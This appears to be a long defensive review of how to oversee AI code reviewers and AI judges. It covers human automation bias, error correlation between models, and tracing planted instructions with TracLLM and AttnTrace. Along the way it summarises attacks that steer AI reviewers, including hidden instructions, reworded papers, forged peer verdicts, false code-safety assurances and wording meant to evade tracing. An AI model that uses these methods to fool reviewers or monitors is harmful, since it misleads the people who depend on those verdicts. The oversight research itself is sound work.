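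The task in *EduPanel* (2026) is closer to rechecking a verdict. Experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the right ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. If the firm's checkers also caught 44% of steered verdicts, rechecking all 1,000 would give a 94% chance of catching at least one of the five, so no sample would reach 95%.

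People may be least reliable on the cases where an overseer needs them most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 low-confidence questions, most of which the AI got wrong. When participants saw the AI's suggestions, 77% adopted correct ones and 61% adopted incorrect ones.

A good track record could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

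But the experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed. Beck and colleagues tested a shorter run directly. They made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven.

Some studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing default judgments (court rulings against someone who didn't respond to a claim) caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also benefited from its correct recommendations, which matters because people working without the AI did worse than the AI alone on every legal requirement.

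*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The cadets differ from the public in many ways, so their training may not explain the difference.

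An overseer should therefore expect experienced staff to do better than online workers on familiar work. But people may do much worse when someone is trying to deceive them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted human auditors with varying experience in the field told sabotaged research from honest research barely better than chance. Their AUROC was 0.59, which means that a randomly chosen sabotaged case drew more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

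Checkers may also skip part of the work or ask an AI to do it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, including comments about the papers' code. One scientist agreed with a comment but admitted they had not read all of the code. Another checked comments by asking Claude Code. Using an AI may be a sensible way to save time, but the firm would then record a second AI verdict as a human one, and whatever influenced the first AI might also influence the second.

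### What helps checkers

The simplest improvement is to have checkers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of the 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29.

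The 7% can't be compared directly with the rates above, because it counts all assessments, not just those with wrong advice. The study also had no group that saw the AI's estimate first, so it can't show that judging first made the difference. But whether or not judging first reduces the AI's influence, it leaves a record of what the checker thought before the AI could have influenced them.

Several other works give similar advice. The first step of the checking procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is to establish the answer independently. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research process in which people approve each choice of method before they can see its result, so that a welcome result can't influence the choice. A firm could apply this by giving checkers the code without the AI's report or the author's description, and asking for a written verdict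 before showing them either.

Checkers also need as much reason to disagree as to agree. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than workers who only had to click. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse, but an overseer looking for rare steered verdicts will usually care more about the missed errors.

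Many review forms have the same bias, because "approve" takes one click and "reject" needs an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document a reason whether they agree or disagree, keeping their workloads manageable, and auditing some of their agreements.

In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. Holding people responsible for their decisions may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

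Good evidence can help a great deal if it points to the problem. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 90 people to three groups and showed them ten statements about visits to a shopping website. Four were false, including one that put a ratio at over 2,000 when it was 1,844. People rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

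| What people saw with each statement | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps of the analysis, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with no evidence tended to believe the false statements. People with the code were unsure about them on average, even though the code and its output contained enough to spot the errors. In the last row, the display had already marked every error, so the excellent result shows that people respond to an accurate warning. It doesn't show that they would notice a false statement if the display marked nothing, which is the situation a checker faces when steering has worked.

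An AI that helps people search the evidence may be more realistic. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written research paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found one planted error between them. The other four, who also had a detailed record of the research and an AI that could answer questions about it, found an average of 3.5 each.

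The groups are tiny, and Queen and colleagues built the system they were testing. The second group also had more to look at, so the record may have helped as much as the AI did. That group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors, so reviewers still had to judge what the AI told them. One reviewer questioned a numerical error the AI had reported, and the AI withdrew the claim.

A clearer display of an AI's work doesn't necessarily make people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing what an AI agent had done and what it had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. An overseer who looked only at speed or the checkers' opinions of the display would have thought it worked.

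Another approach is to hide some of the AI's answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in a randomised study of clinicians. Withholding some answers reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions, but the clinicians missed more cases in which something was wrong, which is the most serious kind of mistake for a firm worried about false "safe" verdicts.

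Noticing a problem also doesn't help unless someone acts on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the wrong AI ratings but revised their own in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI was right. A recheck should therefore end with a decision that someone has to act on, such as holding the change until a second person reviews it.

The firm can estimate *s* for its own checkers by mixing known wrong verdicts into their ordinary work, as it does to measure an AI reviewer's miss rate. If the checkers catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, and the firm needs to recheck about 750 of its 1,000 verdicts for a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong verdict. But with only 20 test cases, the true figure could be as low as 39%, in which case rechecking all 1,000 would give only a 92% chance.

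## Comparing the verdicts of different models

People can recheck only some verdicts, but a second AI model could recheck all 1,000 of the firm's verdicts every week. If it reviews the same change and reaches the opposite verdict, one of the two models is wrong, so a person knows which verdicts to check without already knowing the right answer. If both verdicts are "safe", they may both be correct, or they may be a *false agreement*, in which two reviewers accept the same false claim. A person can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

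### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate false agreement from each reviewer's error rate and their *error correlation*, which is how far they tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 (independent) to 1. The error rate here is the share of false claims that a reviewer accepts, such as the share of vulnerable changes it calls safe. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is:

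*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, a better one accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims (0.10 × 0.05). A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises this by about 1.6 percentage points, to about 2.1%. They can't both accept more than 5%, because the better model accepts no more than that. They reach this limit at a correlation of about 0.69, which is the highest possible because at least half of the weaker model's errors are on claims the better model rejects.

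| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other model exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69 | 5% | None |

An overseer can know exactly how accurate each model is and still not know whether comparing their verdicts will expose nearly all of the better model's errors or none.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much errors overlap between pairs of 15 open models on five sets of true-or-false claims, ranging from simple facts to film reviews. They used each model's yes-or-no answers and *probes*, small classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When asked directly, both models in an average pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. With one kind of probe, the figure was 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more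 accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. On average, the weaker probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

### Pairing models from different companies

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family, meaning one that a different developer built and trained, helped very little. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). About half of all false agreement came from the error rates alone, which a change of family does not improve. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer can gain much more by measuring particular pairs than by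 choosing a different family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A firm that buys reviews from two vendors could therefore get nearly the same opinion from both.

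These percentages can't serve as correlations in the formula. With only two possible verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same case.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much newer models' errors overlap. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two AI responses was better in 400 test cases. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

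Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough comparison of two possible partners for a leading model with an 8% error rate.

| Second model | Both wrong | First model's errors exposed | Cases where the verdicts split | Splits where the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 4.8% | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| A small open model | 3.6% | 55% | 35% | 13% |

The small model would expose more of the first model's errors, but someone would have to investigate more than five times as many splits, and the first model would have been right in most of them. The better partner depends on how much checking the overseer can do. The correlations also vary with the task. On a second set of cases, about safety, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

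### Panels of models

Some organisations use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. In theory, a panel of independent reviewers who are each right more often than not should become more reliable as it grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

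The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is approximately:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The average error correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Five judges would have provided almost two. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). These figures don't mean that two models could replace the panel.

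All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an overseer would need cases with known answers to find out which judge was best.

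People often disagree about sentences like these, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Kohli warns that the results might differ for code review.

A panel can still find more than any one of its members if the overseer collects their findings instead of counting votes. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, all the systems together found many more of the planted errors than the best one alone. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only one system noticed. Hossain and colleagues also warn about voting. They examined 319 cases in which a majority of ten judges was wrong, and removing one group of judges with similar errors would have corrected the verdict in 104 of them.

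### Asking about a claim and its opposite

An overseer normally needs the right answers to measure false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without them, by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite. In one pair, the claims were that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have agreed on the false one, and the overseer can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

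Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The overseer can see these six contradictions and infer that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. The overseer can't tell these answers from correct ones because they are just as consistent.

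The check therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors and can't show that two models have none. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that 2% to 11% were false without any known answers. The check may find least with the most polished models, because a model trained to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself. The claims in each pair also need to be written so that they can't both be true, since otherwise accepting both doesn't prove an error.

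A firm could ask its AI code reviewers whether a change introduces a vulnerability and, in a separate session, whether it introduces none. Models that answer yes to both questions are unreliable on that change. But successful steering would probably not cause this contradiction. A description that persuades a model that the code is secure should make it answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the check can't detect the error. The check is therefore better for finding unreliable reviewers before the firm uses them than for finding steered verdicts afterwards.

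### One model's surprise at another's answer

Two models can also disagree to different degrees. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, so a second model can be used to calculate how unlikely each piece of the first one's answer is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used this *cross-model surprise* to look for wrong answers. The score is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities. If the second model gives each piece a probability of 50%, the score is 2, and if it gives each one 10%, the score is 10.

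In one example, a model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A second model gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as suspicious. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty distinguished them only 59% of the time. For one pair of models, the second model's probabilities distinguished them 90% of the time, while the first model's uncertainty did no better than chance. The method worked less well on maths problems that needed several steps.

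Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with up to eight billion parameters. The method also needs the second model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. The method's main advantage is its lower cost. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers predicts errors better, but costs at least ten times as much. A firm worried about a few very harmful verdicts should probably pay for this fuller review. A firm with too many verdicts to do that could use surprise to decide which ones to review again.

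Measuring one model's surprise at another's verdict has the same weakness as any other comparison between models. If a false description leads both models to judge a change safe, the second model's surprise at the verdict "safe" will be low.

### What changes when someone manipulates the material

None of these measurements used manipulated material. Manipulation can increase both the models' error rates and the correlation between their errors. As an invented example, suppose a misleading description raises two models' error rates from 10% and 5% to 60% and 40%. They would both accept 24% of the bad changes if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, they would both accept 36%, and the weaker model would reject only a tenth of the bad changes that the better one accepted. A low rate of false agreement on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how a pair of models will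 perform under attack.

Yang and colleagues tested whether rewording papers to raise their scores from one AI reviewer also raised their scores from another. The table shows the average number of points the edits added on a ten-point scale.

| Reviewer the edits were designed for | Claude Sonnet 4's score | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
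| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points with the intended reviewer and 0.57 with a reviewer from the other company. Using a second company's model therefore reduced the effect of the edits but did not eliminate it. Some of the increase may have come from changes in what the papers claimed. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and edited papers and judged the scientific content to be the same in only 20.

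Simpler rewriting also worked on several AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI rewrites of 60 papers raised scores by an average of 0.45 points across three AI reviewers from two companies, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. The rewriting didn't require knowing which model would review the paper. Li and colleagues expect that abstracts designed for several models would work better on other models than theirs did.

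Models differ much more in how they respond to hidden instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that such instructions greatly increased the scores several models gave but had little effect on GPT-5.4's. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in material for compliance documents and found an average success rate of 89.7% against the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Comparing a model that follows such an instruction with one that ignores it would often expose the attempt. But attacks meant to falsify the documents' content still worked on Claude Sonnet 5 in 45% of trials, while those that told it to override its task never did.

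False evidence can also work across model families. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), fake news articles written by a Qwen model reversed 76% of the eligible forecasts of a model based on Llama. If two models believe a false report because it looks real, that shared mistake will make them agree. The effect of framing on different models is less predictable. In SEVRA-Bench, for instance, emotional appeals worked well on Grok Code Fast but not on DeepSeek V4-Flash.

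Adding more reviewers has had mixed results. In Maloyan's *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on AI judges succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model and 19.3% against a committee of seven different models, though the improvement over the best single model would have been smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well AI judges recognise harmful output from models under attack. It found that many judges performed close to chance and that averaging several of them didn't solve the problem. In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden instructions raised a paper's average rating from 5.72 to 7.33 and brought the ratings of four simulated reviewers closer together. Some of the rewording by Li and colleagues had also brought repeated ratings from one model closer together.

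None of the peer-review experiments reports how often the same manipulated paper fooled both reviewers in a given pair. An overseer needs that figure and can't calculate it from average score increases. If an edit fools each of two reviewers on 40% of papers, it could fool both on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them.

### Choosing the second model

An overseer choosing a second model to check the main reviewer can give all the models the same test cases and count the errors that each candidate and the main reviewer both miss. Suppose a firm's main reviewer misses ten of 100 planted vulnerabilities. Candidate A misses 20, including six of those ten. Candidate B misses 30, but only four of the ten. B is less accurate overall but the better second reviewer, because it would catch six of the main reviewer's ten misses, while A would catch four.

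Ten misses are too few to be sure, since the share that A exposes could be anywhere from 17% to 69% by the Wilson formula used earlier. The firm should keep adding cases until the main reviewer has missed several dozen. It should also compare how often each candidate rejects good code.

The firm should then repeat the test with misleading descriptions and claims of earlier approval. A pair of models that does well on plain material may fail together on this material. A model's size does not reliably predict how it will do. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* found that the small models were the easiest to manipulate, but *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found that larger models were often more vulnerable to planted instructions because they were better at following instructions in general.

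The model that produced the work under review also matters. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. If one company's model wrote the code, another company's model should review it.

The firm should keep its choice of second model private and could vary it. An author who has practised on one reviewer can't be sure the same wording will work on another, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest it sometimes will.

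### What to show each model

Each model should review the original material in a separate session, without seeing the other's verdict, because another reviewer's verdict is a kind of framing. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested 56 models by giving them arguments for a wrong answer. An argument attributed to an expert changed their answers in 55% of trials, and a claim that most people agreed with the wrong answer changed them in 21%. Similar remarks that didn't favour a wrong answer had an effect in fewer than 1% of trials.

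Someone could also forge the other reviewer's verdict. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that such false quotations misled panels of models that judge both images and text. The trading agents that Wang and Saxena tested did far better when three analysts worked separately than when they debated, which is another reason to keep the reviews separate.

The firm could also give the second model only the code, without the author's description, so that the description can't mislead both models. But if the verdicts differ, the cause could be either the change of model or the missing description. The firm can then test the other two combinations, giving the first model the code alone and the second model both the code and the description. If both models' verdicts are "safe" with the description and "unsafe" without it, the description is the likely cause.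 If one model's verdict is "unsafe" both times, the models probably differ in how well they can analyze the code.

The reviews should share as little as possible apart from the material itself. If both models rely on the same program to unpack a file or extract text from a PDF, a fault in that program will affect both reviews.

### What to do when the verdicts differ

A split between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which model is right or whether steering occurred, since models often disagree over honest work. If the second model rejects three of the firm's five steered changes and 5% of the other 995, the firm will have about 53 splits a week, and only three will involve steering.

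The firm can reduce this number by repeating both reviews, because some splits will be due to random variation. For those that remain, it should ask the model that said "unsafe" to identify the flaw and the exact lines of code, then have a person check them before the change is accepted. Asking a third model to break the tie is risky, because a misleading description that worked on one of the first two may well work on the third, and those two would then outvote the only model that had noticed the problem.

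The firm also needs to check some of the cases in which both models said "safe", because every false agreement is among them. Checking a random sample lets the firm estimate how many false agreements there are. If it can train probes on the models' internal activity, it can start with the cases about which either probe was least certain. Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims this way and found that about 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

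### When a test suite is a better second opinion

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. The author's description isn't an input to the tests, so a false claim of earlier approval there can't influence the results. This can make a test suite a better check on the main reviewer than a second AI model, even if the model is more accurate than the tests. Suppose the main reviewer misses 10% of vulnerabilities. A second model that misses 20%, with an error correlation of 0.5, would catch only 20% of the main reviewer's misses. A test suite that misses 60% would catch 40% of them if its errors were independent of the reviewer's.

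Ordinary software's errors may not be fully independent of a model's, since an obscure flaw can escape both the model and the people who wrote the software's tests. But there is some evidence that such software is a useful check. In Thornton's experiment, giving the reviewing model the results of a scanning program recovered more missed flaws than having the same model read the code twice, once with its comments and once without.

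A test suite is most useful when the firm can state exactly what the code must do, for example that a customer can never see another customer's payments. It doesn't check requirements that nobody wrote a test for. The firm should also run its own copy of the tests, because the author of a change may be able to edit the copy submitted with it.

A journal can check a paper's reported numbers by rerunning the analysis on the same data, and an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance. Neither check can settle whether an experiment was worth doing or whether management's estimate of future losses is reasonable. On these questions, a second AI model may still raise an objection that the first one missed, and a person will have to judge it.

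## Tracing a verdict back to its evidence

Once two reviewers disagree and an overseer suspects that a verdict is wrong, the overseer has to trace it back to the material that produced it. This means finding the passages that caused the verdict, checking whether their claims are true, and keeping a record that makes both possible later.

In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advice to a Reddit joke among the texts the model had read. Finding the joke explains the advice but doesn't show that it is wrong. Recognizing the error takes some knowledge of food. Nobody could have found the joke without knowing which pages the model had read.

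### Finding the passages that caused a verdict

*Context attribution* means computing which passages of the input caused a model's output. Rerunning a code review without the author's account is a crude form of this, because it removes one large block of text. For a more precise result, an overseer could remove one passage at a time and measure how much the probability of the same verdict falls. This method fails when the material contains the same false assurance twice, because the model can rely on either copy when the other is gone.

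Testing each passage alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss passages that affect the verdict mainly in combination. For example, a note in a company's file might tell the AI auditor to apply the policy in an appendix, and the appendix might misstate that policy.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, handles both cases. It adds the passages to the model's input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each passage raises the probability of the verdict. If the verdict requires two passages together, whichever comes second raises the probability from 0 to 100%. If either passage is enough, whichever comes first does so. Each passage is in that position in half of the orders, so each scores 50% in both cases. But a long document has far too many orders to try them all. With 200 passages, even 20 random orders would take 4,000 runs of the model.

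TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages first:

1. Divide the material into passages of, say, 100 words, and put them into a few large groups.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the output, for example with Shapley values.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat the scoring until every group is a single passage.

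With 200 passages, the method takes six rounds and involves at most ten groups at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that it finds every responsible passage if there are no more than five and the output appears either only when all of them are present or whenever any one of them is. A real verdict may not fit either pattern.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found a faster method that uses a model's *attention weights*, numbers inside the model that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the piece it is writing. AttnTrace gives a model the material and the finished output, then reads off the weights. It scores each passage by its five most heavily weighted pieces, because averaging over the whole passage would dilute the signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages push towards the same output, so AttnTrace averages the scores from 30 random samples,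 each containing 40% of the passages.

The table compares these methods on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction five times in a long document. In the other, they added five texts containing false information to the database that the model searched. Each method had to name five passages.

| Method | Passages with planted instructions found | Seconds per answer | False texts found | Seconds per answer |
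|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 13% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Testing each passage alone | 77% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Shapley values, few orders | 55% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 17% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 81% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

AttnTrace's 81% is close to the maximum. The five instructions overlapped about six passages on average, so a method limited to five passages could find at most about 82% of them.

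Testing each passage alone found planted text nearly as well as TracLLM and took about 1% as long, but only because each planted text worked without the others. When the answer depended on two planted instructions together, testing each passage alone found 14% of the instructions, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

Asking the model for its sources takes little effort, but an attacker can influence that answer too. GPT-4o cited 88% of the false texts in one dataset. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to each false text that discouraged the model from citing it, the figure fell to 50%.

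### What attribution needs before it can help

Both methods start from an output that someone already knows is wrong. The researchers had planted the wrong answers in their experiments, but in practice the error would first have to be found by a user, a fact-checker or another test. Both methods also return the most influential passages whether or not anyone tried to steer the verdict, so a firm that ran either one on 1,000 unsteered verdicts would get 5,000 passages, none of them evidence of steering.

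Even when no error is known, a reviewer can use attribution to pick out the most influential passages and send only those to a program that detects hidden instructions. On its own, one such program flagged every long document as malicious. When it examined only the top three passages from AttnTrace, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, and it missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks, depending on the type. At that rate, the firm in the earlier example would still get about 60 false alarms a week from its 995 honest verdicts. Because the program looks for instructions, it might not notice an ordinary false description.

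Attribution is more useful once an investigation has begun. In a test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini strongly recommended accepting a real paper that contained a hidden instruction. The attribution method AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first. The test covered only one paper, and the instruction was blatant.

Outsiders can't see the attention weights of a commercial model such as GPT-4o-mini, so AttnTrace used those of Llama 3.1 8B instead. The result therefore describes how a different model weighed the text. An overseer can check it by deleting the passages AttnTrace identified and running the original model again. When the researchers did this with GPT-5, the share of cases in which planted instructions produced the wrong answer fell from 60% to zero.

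An attacker might try to keep a planted passage from being traced by wording it so that the model pays it little attention. The researchers used an automated search to find such wording, but AttnTrace still found the planted passage in every successful attack. Splitting an instruction into four pieces hid it somewhat better. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it named five passages, and 88% to 98% when it named ten.

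Two more specialised methods from 2026 are PromptLocate, which looks for planted instructions, and RAGOrigin, which traces wrong answers to false texts in a database that a model searches. When the AttnTrace team ran PromptLocate on long documents, 93% of the text it marked was harmless. Tracing methods designed for such databases, including RAGOrigin, did about as well as AttnTrace on standard attacks but poorly on split instructions. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, so an overseer should test the methods independently before choosing one.

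No attribution method can point to something that isn't in the material, such as a side agreement that a company left out of the file. Attribution also can't trace an error that comes from the model's own training. Wang and colleagues suggest a rough test for such errors. If the model gives the same output without the material, the model itself is probably at least part of the cause.

### Why false assurances do more harm than false alarms

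Once the overseer knows which passages mattered, someone has to check whether they are true. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how well AI code reviewers do this without being asked. They wrote a program that examines C and C++ code without running it and produces notes about risky operations. A note might be, for example, an assurance that the code checks a number before using it or a warning that the check is missing.

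Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Eleven model configurations from four companies ran 16,572 audits. The code stayed the same while the notes accompanying it changed. Some vulnerable functions came with a false assurance that the missing check was there, and some repaired functions came with a false alarm that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone can't explain the difference.

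The table shows how often the first four configurations reached the right verdict.

| Configuration | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Repaired, true notes | Repaired, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen-Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

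Each comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers fewer than 30 functions, so the model's 14-point drop could be due to chance. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances cut detection by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7 Max. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they made both versions of DeepSeek Flash more accurate.

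The models' answers suggest why. When a note falsely warned that a check was missing, the models usually went to the relevant line, found the check and passed the function, but when a note falsely said a check was there, they more often repeated the claim and moved on. DeepSeek Flash without reasoning disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

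asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

If notes only made a model more or less likely to flag code, false assurances would raise the share of "safe" verdicts about as much as false alarms raised the share of "vulnerable" ones, and the asymmetry between the two would be near zero. Across the seven new models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The average asymmetry was 16 points (95% interval 10 to 24). This qualifies the finding by Shahriar and colleagues that framing mostly changes how often models flag code. When a model can check a claim against the code, it also matters whether the claim prompts the model to check.

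Someone who wants a flaw to pass will naturally supply assurances, such as a false note that last year's auditors cleared a question or a description of a code change as routine. An overseer with limited time should therefore first check the claims that support approval.

Showing the models every true note raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance. A firm that adds such notes to its reviews could risk false assurances for little benefit.

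### Checking claims one at a time

The models could usually spot a false assurance if asked. DeepSeek Flash mostly didn't check the claims during the audits, but when Liu and Gao gave it the notes and asked it only to check each claim against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Instructions in the audit prompt to be careful didn't reliably help. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify seemed to work at first, raising detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the contradicting line of code next to the false assurance had no effect. An overseer who improves a prompt on one set of cases should therefore test it on another before relying on it.

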